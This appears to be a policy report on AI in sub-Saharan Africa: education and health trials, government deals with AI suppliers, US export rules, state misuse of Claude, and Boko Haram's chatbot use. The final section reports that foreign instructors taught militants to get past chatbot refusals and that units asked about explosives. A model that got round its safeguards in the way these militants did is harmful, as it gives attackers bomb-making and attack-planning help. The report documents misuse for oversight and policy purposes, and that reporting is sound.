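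The estimated gain of 0.26 SD has a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Google and Fab AI equate the gain, which followed about 15 hours with a chatbot, with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That comparison reflects how little pupils learn in an ordinary year as much as how well Gemini taught them. Pupils in low- and middle-income countries typically advance by only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a whole school year, according to World Bank research cited in the essay *Five recent AI tutoring studies*.

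Results also differed between the two grades in the trial. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, so the difference may be partly due to chance, but a ministry should not assume that the average effect applies to every age group.

Pupils seem to have learned how to use the tool as the trial went on. The share of messages in conversations where they mainly sought an answer fell from 25% in the first week to 1% in late November. Google used one of its own models to classify the messages, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The test scores are more independent, because an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

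Neither extra teaching time nor better training can explain the gain. Both groups had the same number of maths periods, and all the teachers took the same one-day course before the draw. Many also taught classes of both kinds. But the Gemini classes also got tablets, a new lesson structure and work in pairs, and a monitor at each school charged the tablets and fixed technical problems. To separate the effect of the AI from the effects of these other changes, the trial would have needed a third group of classes that did ordinary maths exercises on the same tablets.

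*One Click Away* reports on a trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils used the online maths programme Khan Academy together with its AI tutor. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, much the same as pupils elsewhere have gained from Khan Academy alone, so the AI may have added little. It could add more in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce and few pupils have any other individual help.

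### After-school English in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme for first-year senior secondary pupils in Benin City, the capital of Edo State. The nine participating schools already had computer labs. About half of the eligible pupils volunteered, and the researchers randomly chose which of them could attend twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Pupils worked in pairs with Copilot, starting from a prompt that told it to act as a tutor, while a teacher walked around and kept them on task.

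The often-quoted gain of 0.31 SD in this trial comes from a test that also covered AI and digital skills, where pupils who had used a chatbot for six weeks had an obvious advantage. The gain in English alone was 0.24 SD. On the schools' own end-of-year English exam, which covered far more than the programme had taught, it was 0.21 SD. This result is the most convincing because the programme's designers did not write the exam. All three gains are well above the median of 0.10 SD that De Simone and colleagues cite for education trials in low- and middle-income countries.

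It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the AI. The comparison group got no extra lessons, while the Copilot group got about 13 additional hours of supervised English. De Simone and colleagues argue that extra time with a teacher usually achieves little unless it is one-to-one or in small groups, and these sessions averaged 30 pupils. That is a good reason to think Copilot contributed, but three members of the team acknowledge in the World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI* that they "cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot alone."

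In addition, 36% of the Copilot group and 50% of the comparison group missed the final test. The trial exaggerates the gain if the absent pupils in the comparison group were mostly strong, and understates it if they were mostly weak. The researchers calculated how much the missing pupils could have distorted the result and still found a positive effect. The size of the effect is less certain, because leaving out the largest school, which had a third of the Copilot group, halves the gain on the combined test to 0.16 SD.

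In an earlier trial in Ghana, in 2023, pupils aged 8 to 14 used Rori, an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp, for an hour a week on phones provided by the programme, without computer labs. According to *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, their scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.1 points, compared with 2.1 points for pupils without Rori, although a quarter of the 637 pupils dropped out of the data. A shared phone may therefore be enough for some kinds of tutoring.

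### A second opinion for Kenyan clinicians

The best trial for isolating the effect of AI took place at Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned these officers to two groups, as they report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Both groups used the same electronic records, but for one group the software also sent the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The advice appeared without the officer asking for it, and the officer could ignore it.

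The researchers counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers reversed the order, giving the AI group the lower risk, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic accounted for 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the other group's. The adjusted difference could still be due to chance. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

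This result rules out a dramatic benefit, but there could still be a smaller, useful one. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. They say that detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

Other measures did improve. A panel of family doctors reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical tool at Penda, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so an officer can make fewer mistakes without changing many outcomes. But the software also let officers copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may look better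 than the care patients received. The trial found no improvement in how officers used antibiotics for fever or managed high blood pressure.

Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest. She credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She says she would have sent the child home without the tool. An infant with an undetected heart defect may seem well 14 days later, in which case the trial would have recorded no failure.

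Officers also left much of the advice unused, so access to it helped less than it could have. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts, which warned of a serious problem, and considered 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases, and in at least 521 of these the officer had not followed the advice fully.

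Penda may also be a hard place to show an improvement because it already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback. A rural public clinic has more room to improve, though it may have no electronic records for an AI to check. These differences matter in practice because OpenAI and the Gates Foundation are backing the use of AI in other African clinics.

### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with Kenyan business owners. It is now mainly of historical interest because it used the 2023 version of GPT-4. The researchers recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements. The typical participant was 26, had a degree and had been in business for a year. Half got a WhatsApp assistant that answered each question with three to five suggestions. The others got links to business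 guides from the International Labour Organization, which served as a placebo. Both groups received regular reminders, so comparing them isolates the effect of the AI advice fairly well.

Revenue and profit did not change significantly on average, but owners who had been doing badly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the assistant. Those who had been doing well may have done about 15% better, though that gain on its own could be due to chance. These are large effects given that the median owner typed only about 60 words to the assistant in total, according to the appendix by Otis and colleagues. Owners reported their own revenue and profit, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the gap between the two groups.

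In the 2024 working paper, the researchers thought weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. The later published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the gap to which advice the owners followed, since neither the questions nor the answers seemed to explain it. Weaker owners often chose generic suggestions such as discounts and advertising, while one stronger owner added electronics repairs and gas refills to a shop. A discount reduces the profit on every sale, so it helps only if it brings in enough new customers, while a service that nobody nearby offers can bring in new income.

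A current model would probably give better advice and ask more about the business first. But the owner would still decide what to do, and an owner with poor judgement could choose badly even from a list of sensible ideas.

### Who gains most

In the school trials too, pupils who started ahead gained more. The Sierra Leone estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations (SD) for a pupil who began one SD above the average in maths, but only about 0.06 SD for one who began one SD below it. In Edo State, pupils with better marks and pupils from richer homes gained more, although weaker and poorer pupils also benefited. For many of the poorer pupils, the sessions were among their first experiences of using a computer.

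Girls gained more than boys in Edo State, but De Simone and colleagues warn that one low-performing girls' school may explain the difference. The Sierra Leone trial found no significant difference between boys and girls. The Penda study planned to compare types of patient rather than types of clinician, so it is unclear whether weaker officers gained more or less than stronger ones.

A likely reason for the pattern is that using a chatbot well takes some knowledge of the subject. A pupil who half understands fractions can ask a useful question and notice a wrong answer, while one who doesn't understand them at all may not know what to type. Reading scores made almost no difference to how much pupils gained, even though poor reading could also make a chatbot hard to use and teachers in Sierra Leone complained about it. This may be because several teachers paired stronger pupils with weaker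 ones, so a child who struggled to read often had a partner who could.

Supervision may also explain why the weaker business owners lost money while weaker pupils in Edo State still gained. The pupils had a teacher in the room and an AI tutor that kept to the curriculum, while the business owners had only their own judgement. None of these trials compared supervised and unsupervised use of the same tool, so this is a plausible guess.

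### Unsupported use, lasting effects and national scale

Most Africans who use AI have no monitor, trained teacher or researcher to help them. Google and Fab AI note that voluntary take-up of new tools and programmes is often around 5%, far below the 69% of pupils who completed the planned hours in Sierra Leone. The earlier Penda study found that the AI reduced errors only when there was an active effort to get clinicians to use it. Surveys of self-reported use count people who use AI without such support, but don't measure what they achieve.

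The longest follow-up in the four trials was about two months after people got the tool, and two possible harms could take years to appear. De Simone and colleagues cite a study in Türkiye which found that AI can harm pupils' learning in the longer term if they rely on it too much. Agweyu and colleagues worry that clinicians' own skills could similarly decline if they come to depend on the software.

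De Simone and colleagues nevertheless project that a full school year of the Edo programme would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD, depending on attendance. They assume each additional session would add as much as the earlier ones did. Six weeks of data cannot justify that assumption, and the year-long gain in Tennessee was less than a tenth of the lowest projection.

A national programme would spend mostly on people and equipment rather than on AI. In the Penda trial, GPT-4o cost $0.04 per patient, or about $200 for the whole AI group. Spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15 per patient, more than the model cost, but the researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and it excludes the cost of the surrounding software. The Kenyan AI business adviser cost a few dollars per participant, compared with hundreds for most training courses.

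The Edo programme cost $48 per pupil for six weeks, even though Copilot was free. De Simone and colleagues estimate that adding one more pupil would cost $9, and that a programme lasting a full school year would cost $124 per pupil. Much of the initial spending went on lesson materials that other schools could reuse, so a larger programme should cost less per pupil. But its organisers would have to include schools without computer labs. They would also have to keep the equipment working. Nine teachers in the Sierra Leone focus groups named power or internet failures as an obstacle, even though every school had a monitor.

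## Agreements, rules and withdrawals: how governments gain and lose access

A government that wants AI in every clinic or school, rather than only the dozen or so in a trial, usually needs an agreement with a supplier. In sub-Saharan Africa, the parties tend to announce these agreements without publishing them, so outsiders know much more about the goals than about the terms.

### Rwanda's memorandum with Anthropic

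In February 2026 Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Anthropic describes it as its first formal multi-sector partnership with an African government. Government programmers get Claude, its coding tool Claude Code, training and API credits. Anthropic will also support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce deaths from malaria and childbirth. The memorandum incorporates a 2025 education agreement, which included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for Rwandan educators and a Claude-based learning companion for students in eight African countries.

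The memorandum is non-binding (Sofi, 2026, *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government*), so neither side has to deliver any of this. The parties had not shared the details when Harris (2026) reported on it in *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?* In its announcement, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, the government promises "strong country ownership", but neither that announcement nor Anthropic's explains where Rwandan data would go, what Claude would cost once the credits ran out, or who would own a model adapted to Rwandan health records.

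The education work has the best evidence of delivery. Anthropic, the training company ALX and the Rwandan government reported first-year results in November 2026 (Whitehead, 2026, *ALX, Anthropic and Rwanda Report First-Year Results of AI Learning Partnership*). But the partners were reporting on their own programme, and finding out whether pupils learned more would take a randomised trial like the one in Sierra Leone.

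Sofi argues that Rwanda could become dependent on Anthropic even though the memorandum is not binding. Once civil servants have learned Claude Code and the health ministry has designed its procedures around Claude, Anthropic could raise its prices or retire a model, and Rwanda would have no agreed remedy. Sofi compares this with Africa's dependence on Huawei, the Chinese company that built about 70% of the continent's 4G networks, which some governments would now find too expensive to replace.

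The comparison probably overstates the problem, because replacing a phone network means buying new equipment for a whole country, while a programmer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. Testing the new model is harder, particularly in health, where the ministry would have to repeat its checks before patients relied on the model's answers.

Experts Harris interviewed disagree about the deal. Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance considers it a way for Anthropic to capture a market, because Rwanda's programmers will learn one company's tools. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, welcomes the access to recent models but warns Rwanda to make sure Anthropic does not misuse the country's data.

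No outside body reviewed the memorandum before the parties signed it, and Sofi found no rule anywhere that requires such a review. Rwanda has since approved a national AI agency (Whitehead, *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, June 2026). The agency could review future agreements, but it would be part of the government that signs them.

### Horizon 1000

The Gates Foundation and OpenAI have committed $50 million to Horizon 1000, a programme they announced in January 2026. It aims to equip 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa with AI tools by 2028, starting in Rwanda. According to ICTworks, a blog on technology in international development, the published terms do not specify whether patients' data will leave the country, who will own any model adapted to that data, or who will pay after 2028. By default, OpenAI processes ChatGPT requests in the United States. Customers can pay to have them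 processed in a particular region, but the announcements do not mention whether Horizon 1000 will do so.

Running the models may be a small part of the cost, although ICTworks is particularly worried about paying for it after the funding ends. The budget is $50,000 per clinic over three years, including training and technical support. In the Penda trial in Nairobi, GPT-4o cost $0.04 per patient. At that rate, a clinic that saw 100 patients a day would pay about $1,500 a year, or roughly $4,400 over three years. Finding money for the technicians, computers and internet connection is likely to be harder.

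### Kenya's agreements and refusals

Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic in September 2026. It covers skills, research, AI safety and evaluation, education, health and public services, according to Radio Generation's *Kenya, Anthropic deepen responsible AI collaboration* (2026). The parties also agreed that the technology should comply with Kenyan law and suit the country's languages and priorities. The declaration is more detailed on legal terms than Rwanda's announcement, but no budget or number of licences has been published.

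The terms of a deal can change under pressure, as they did in Kenya. In December 2025 the country signed a five-year, $1.6 billion health agreement with the United States that included data sharing. ICTworks reports that an earlier draft would have given US agencies access to the national health database under US law. After a consumer group sued, the High Court suspended the data-sharing provisions, and the parties amended the agreement so that Kenyan law prevails. The Court of Appeal then temporarily lifted the suspension, and a final ruling is due on 30 October 2026. Ghana, Nigeria and Zambia rejected separate agreements that would have moved health data abroad. These were not AI contracts, but a ministry negotiating with an AI company could also demand that national law prevail and that data stay in the country.

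Kenya also held back from the commitments that Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 wanted for their planned $1 billion data centre, and the project stalled. ICTworks calls this a success because the government refused a bad bargain. In an essay for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Amaka Yvonne Onyemenam uses the case to show that a state's limited capacity can block a project. Both readings fit the facts, since Kenya avoided long-term financial guarantees but does not have the data centre.

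### Chinese suppliers

Chinese companies often reach African governments through infrastructure they already supply. Huawei has pledged more than $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories, according to the Social Science Research Council. Onyemenam writes that China combines state-backed loans, network equipment and cheap phones, and that Chinese firms can add AI services to this package at little extra cost.

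Microsoft claims that Huawei promotes DeepSeek in Africa but does not identify a contract with any government, and no such contract appears to be public. So it is unclear what an African ministry would pay for DeepSeek through Huawei, or whether Huawei could end the service. Even a ministry that downloaded the weights might depend on Huawei for the servers.

| Arrangement | Commitment | Data | Price | Exit |
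|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda–Anthropic memorandum | Licences, credits, training and health support; non-binding | No published terms | Anthropic supplies credits; no published price afterwards | No published terms |
| Horizon 1000 | $50 million for 1,000 clinics by 2028 | Place of processing not published | Funding until 2028; no commitment afterwards | Ownership of adapted models not published |
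| Kenya–Anthropic declaration | Cooperation in several fields | Must comply with Kenyan law | No published terms | No published terms |
| DeepSeek's weights on a ministry's own servers | None beyond the licence | Stay on the ministry's servers | Free weights; the ministry pays for hardware and staff | The ministry keeps the weights |

Downloading an open-weight model has the clearest exit terms but comes with the least help. Anthropic promises Rwanda training and technical support, while a ministry that downloads a model has to find its own engineers. Chinese models can also have political restrictions on their answers.

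### The African Union's fund and joint bargaining

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, 52 to 55 African states, depending on the account, endorsed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. According to *An Open Door*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the fund aims to create 500,000 jobs a year and lift 11 million people out of poverty by 2030.

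The funding is much less certain than the aims. ICTworks notes that nobody has published a list of pledges. African AI start-ups raised about $14 million in the second quarter of 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, and at that rate would need about a thousand years to raise $60 billion.

ICTworks describes 12,000 Nvidia GPUs for five countries as the fund's largest hardware purchase. Cassava's private plan involves a similar number of GPUs in the same five countries. These are probably the same chips, in which case the ICTworks description is not evidence that the fund has bought anything.

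South Africa withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 because it contained invented citations, which some people suspected an AI tool had produced.

ICTworks favours having twenty countries buy AI services together instead of negotiating separately. Together they could demand common rules on data, audits and exit, and credibly threaten to choose a rival such as Mistral or DeepSeek. This rarely happens because, according to Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute, coordination between governments is difficult, so each has an incentive to make its own deal. A minister can announce an agreement with Microsoft long before a continental purchasing office is ready to negotiate. A smaller group with similar needs, such as a few East African health ministries, might be easier to organise.

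### Countries that providers do not serve

As of early June 2026, OpenAI's list of supported countries for its API includes every country in sub-Saharan Africa, even Sudan, Somalia, Eritrea and South Sudan. Its separate list for ChatGPT also includes the Central African Republic.

Anthropic is more restrictive than OpenAI. An undated version of Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omits the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo but includes neighbouring Chad, Burundi and Congo-Brazzaville. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes Anthropic's regional restrictions to legal, regulatory and security risks, without giving a reason for each country. The two omitted countries have armed conflicts and are under some international sanctions. US law evidently does not force an American developer to stay out of them altogether, since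 OpenAI serves both.

Google decides separately where to offer the Gemini app and the API, so consumers in a country can get the chatbot before developers there can build with the same model.

These differences affect countries as large as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has more than 100 million inhabitants. A hospital in Kinshasa that follows the rules can build a service on GPT but not on Claude. It could also use an open-weight model without a provider's permission.

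### American rules on chips and weights

The companies decide whom they serve, within limits set by the US government. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for exports of advanced chips. No African country was among the 18 close allies in the top tier.

The rule also controlled the weights of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Cassava's 2,000 GPUs in Cape Town would need about four years to perform that many, if they match Nvidia's H100 and run at 40% of their rated speed. No African developer was likely to train such a model, but an American company might have needed a licence to put a copy of one on a server in Nairobi. The rule did not control weights that a developer had already published, and customers who use a model through an API never receive its weights.

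Brookings doubted that African governments could easily meet the conditions for a licence, since few have the means to enforce safeguards against the use of advanced AI in chemical or biological weapons. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, but kept many of the older controls on chips.

The administration then turned to promoting American technology abroad. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged "full-stack" exports, meaning packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications. It also told federal agencies to assess the national security risks of frontier models. In spring 2026 the government invited companies to propose such packages under its American AI Exports Program. Onyemenam describes the conditions:

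- A package must have five layers, from hardware to applications for sectors such as health.
- The government presumes that the hardware meets its content requirement if at least 51% of the value is American.
- No company from a "country of concern", such as China, may supply any layer.
- A package can include an open-weight model, but an American company has to adapt, secure and support it.

None of the conditions concerns the model's quality. A package could bring an African ministry financing and a quick export licence, but accepting it could make Chinese equipment harder to add later.

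African countries were also missing from the main bilateral agreements. The Carnegie Endowment lists US "Technology Prosperity Deals" with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden, and argues for one with Kenya.

Congress may tighten the rules on chips again. Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced several export-control bills in April 2026, while the Chip Security Act was moving through Congress. That act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places. Although it is aimed at smuggling to China, it could also mean that a data-centre owner in Lagos has to prove its GPUs are still there.

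In June 2026 an executive order set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Although the order disclaims any licensing requirement, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice, partly because of what happened to Anthropic that month.

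### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government gave no advance warning and no date for restoring access, Yasmine Abdillahi notes in an essay for the Atlantic Council.

ICTworks reports that Anthropic complied by disabling the models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running. If a company could reliably check each user's nationality, a similar order might cut off Africans while Americans kept their access.

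The government cited national security. Anthropic said officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards, that worked on Fable 5. The company called this a "misunderstanding" and warned that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing frontier models. The two sides were already in conflict. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a risk to its supply chain.

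The government lifted the suspension on 1 July, after 19 days. African customers lost access to Fable 5 during that time, but neither Abdillahi nor ICTworks names an African ministry, company or clinic whose service stopped working, and no other record of such a loss has emerged. The damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been public for only a few days and Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of partners. Anyone with a product built on an older Claude model could carry on as before.

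The same order would do much more harm if it covered a model that a health service had used for a year. A clinic might have to go back to paper unless it had a tested replacement, which it might be able to switch to within hours.

Hosting a closed American model in Africa would only partly protect access to it. Abdillahi explains that US export controls generally apply to the technology and the company that owns it, wherever the server is. The US government could therefore order an American developer to disable its model in a Johannesburg data centre. Chinese models avoid this risk, but a ministry that relied on a service hosted by a Chinese company would depend on decisions in Beijing.

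Abdillahi compares the case with the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and its companies sold weakened versions abroad. Those controls failed partly because free alternatives made them hard to enforce and partly because European countries acted together. African countries benefited later without having shaped the result. Abdillahi concludes that African governments should negotiate over AI as a bloc now, because building their own infrastructure would take five to ten years. The analogy is imperfect because encryption software ran on ordinary computers, while the largest AI models need scarce chips that the United States can also restrict.

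### African defenders and models that can hack

Anthropic restricted its Mythos models because they are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, an early version of Mythos solved about 73% of expert-level hacking challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. A bank could use such a model to find weaknesses in its own systems before criminals did.

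Anthropic therefore offered access first to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Early members included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the American bank JPMorgan Chase. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency joined later. As of June 2026, its members included no African government, network operator or university, and no African bank was among the named members.

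African organisations could still benefit indirectly. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in Windows, a bank in Accra that installs the update gets the same protection as one in New York. But nobody in the programme has a comparable reason to examine mobile payment software written by a Ghanaian company. Many organisations are also slow to install updates, which can leave them exposed after a flaw becomes public.

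Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, some perhaps without safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* argues that African countries have to respond on that timescale by joining arrangements to share threat information, adopting existing European safety rules and opening negotiations with the developers. Kenya's declaration with Anthropic covers AI safety and evaluation, which gives Kenya a reason to ask for access to restricted models, but the published accounts do not mention such access.

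Being admitted would help only organisations with people who could use the results. In 2023 Nigeria had 8,352 cybersecurity professionals, or one for roughly every 27,000 people, while the United States had one for about every 700. Somebody has to check and install a repair for each flaw an AI system finds. More capable models may do some of that work, but a bank will still want an engineer to approve changes to the system that holds its customers' money.

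### Surveillance and propaganda

Some state agencies get access through ordinary accounts, without a formal agreement. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases concern countries in sub-Saharan Africa, but Anthropic links only one directly to work for an African government.

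| Country | Use of Claude | Who was responsible, according to Anthropic | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | Designing a phone-surveillance platform | A consultant working for the national security authorities | Not rated |
| Central African Republic | Radio scripts and other material favouring the government and Russia | A Russian state-directed operation | 4 |
| Sudan | Testimony for the UN, written to look independent | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | 3 |
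| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 318 articles, mostly supporting the government | A French advertising agency; client unknown | 2 |
| Kenya | Posts praising a minister and attacking the opposition | One local operator; no evidence of government involvement | 1 |

The Kenyan operator chose the message, then asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts that looked like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary people. The operator used the same method to advertise shops. Anthropic found no sign that the posts had reached or influenced real people. It discovered the account after OpenAI reported that someone it had previously removed was active again, so one company's ban had not been enough to stop the campaign. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) notes that Kenya signed the declaration only days after Anthropic published the case.

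The campaign in the Central African Republic reached far more people, because Radio Lengo Songo broadcast its material every day on FM in the capital, Bangui. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts, assess the station's staff and draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia. The operator also tracked opposition politicians and forged government documents. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. Some of the texts were meant for the president's spokesperson, but Anthropic attributes the operation to Russia, not to the Central African government.

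This happened in a country that is not on Anthropic's list of supported places. Anthropic reports that operators of influence campaigns commonly hide their location with foreign phone numbers, intermediaries and virtual private networks (VPNs). A Russian operative has more reason to do this than a nurse in Bangui, so the restriction may exclude lawful users more effectively than the people it is meant to stop.

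In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to develop Lakana 360, a platform for monitoring all three of the country's mobile networks. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of SIM cards involved at about 25 million, roughly one for every person in Mali. *كيف يُستخدم "كلود" في المراقبة والتضليل السياسي في أفريقيا؟* (Arab 48, 2026) gives the fullest description. The consultant designed the platform to bypass a requirement for court permission to see some of the data. An official could enter a phone number and get an intelligence file on its owner. The platform could also recognise voices, flag people who used encryption or VPNs, watch everyone in a chosen area and connect the results to the national register of fingerprints and other biometric data.

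Claude helped to write the software but did not analyse the intercepted calls, so its main effect was to replace a team of engineers. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that AI is making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Without AI, though, a system of this size may have been too expensive to build in Mali.

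None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, so restricting only those models would not have prevented them. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which interrupted the design work but did not shut down the platform. By then the authorities could run it inside Mali on other companies' models.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can see only what people do with Claude. The cases show that a small security service can build such a system with one consultant, but not how many African governments have done so. An agency that used an open-weight model from the start would have had no Claude account for Anthropic to find.

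## Interviews and incident reports: how armed groups and criminals use AI

Most of what is publicly known about how African armed groups use AI comes from former members. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, and published the results in July 2026 as *God has helped us, and so will AI*. The interviewees described special AI units, foreign instructors and paid subscriptions to the same chatbots that Nigerian students and office workers use.

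This was a surprise because earlier researchers had relied mainly on what armed groups post online, and so had found mostly propaganda. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging, "with little sophistication", and gave the example of editing videos and written messages.

### Who spoke to Juelich, and about which years

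Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews, about two per person, with former members of both Boko Haram factions: ISWAP, which belongs to Islamic State, and its rival JAS. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* reports that Juelich has studied the movement for almost a decade and says that getting people to talk still took a lot of trust-building.

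Nobody can draw a random sample from a secret organisation, so interviews can't establish what share of fighters had any contact with AI. Commanders and technicians are well placed to describe how their unit used a chatbot, but not all of those interviewed knew about AI's most dangerous uses. About 10 of the 27 interviewees spoke of AI in connection with explosives, according to Enikos' *«Ρώτα το Grok»* (2026), a Greek news report.

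Sources disagree about when the interviews took place, which matters because chatbots have changed quickly. *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times' review of the 93-page study, dates them to 2025 and 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, but those are probably the dates of the events that people described. Juelich told the news agency AFP that the accounts cover 2023 and 2024, and that one person could speak about 2025, as eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports. Chow's *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (2026) reports that the use of AI continued until mid-2025. Nearly all the testimony is therefore about chatbots now around two years old or older.

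### Instructors, laptops and subscriptions

Former ISWAP members said foreign operatives came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across the faction's territory, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. A commander called the instructors "the white guys", meaning lighter-skinned men from Libya, France and Arab countries. Modern Ghana also mentions instructors from Iraq and Afghanistan.

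The instructors supplied laptops with encryption software and VPNs, along with paid subscriptions to several chatbots. They showed commanders how to phrase questions and get past refusals, and trained users could ask them for help when a chatbot would not answer. Interviewees repeatedly named Islamic State as the source of this support, although Chow describes the instructors only as "likely" members of its network. JAS members said they had also received training, through other jihadist contacts.

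Both factions then set up AI units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives their size as five to 20 people. A former JAS commander described a larger unit, with 23 people in a solar-powered room, in an Al Jazeera article that the Dominican Republic Post republished as *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026). The members included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. They asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for commanders, trained other people and managed the accounts.

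Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves. They sent questions to a commander or the unit and got answers back. The unit was an intermediary, roughly as a charity such as Jacaranda Health is for pregnant women, who also get answers from a model without having an account. Restricting access let leaders keep control and may also have reduced the risk that a careless fighter would give away the group's location or plans.

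The subscriptions were probably a small expense. A standard plan from a leading American company cost about $20 a month in 2024, so ten would have cost $2,400 a year. It may have been harder to find a payment card that the company would accept and that could not be traced to a camp in Borno State. Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria helped manage the accounts and payments, which would have solved that problem.

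Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, all of which are hosted chatbots. Meta and DeepSeek also publish weights, but the interviewees described subscriptions, blocked accounts and switching between accounts, none of which applies to a downloaded model. The study therefore provides strong evidence about the misuse of hosted services and almost no evidence about open-weight models.

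### What the units asked for

The units used chatbots before, during and after attacks. A former ISWAP commander told Juelich that they used them mainly for weapons, surveillance and planning. Other interviewees mentioned logistics, security and reviews of what had gone wrong in a battle. Many of the units' questions, such as how to repair a vehicle, would look harmless to a provider, but others, especially those about explosives, were the kind that safeguards are meant to stop.

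| What former members described | The result they reported | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
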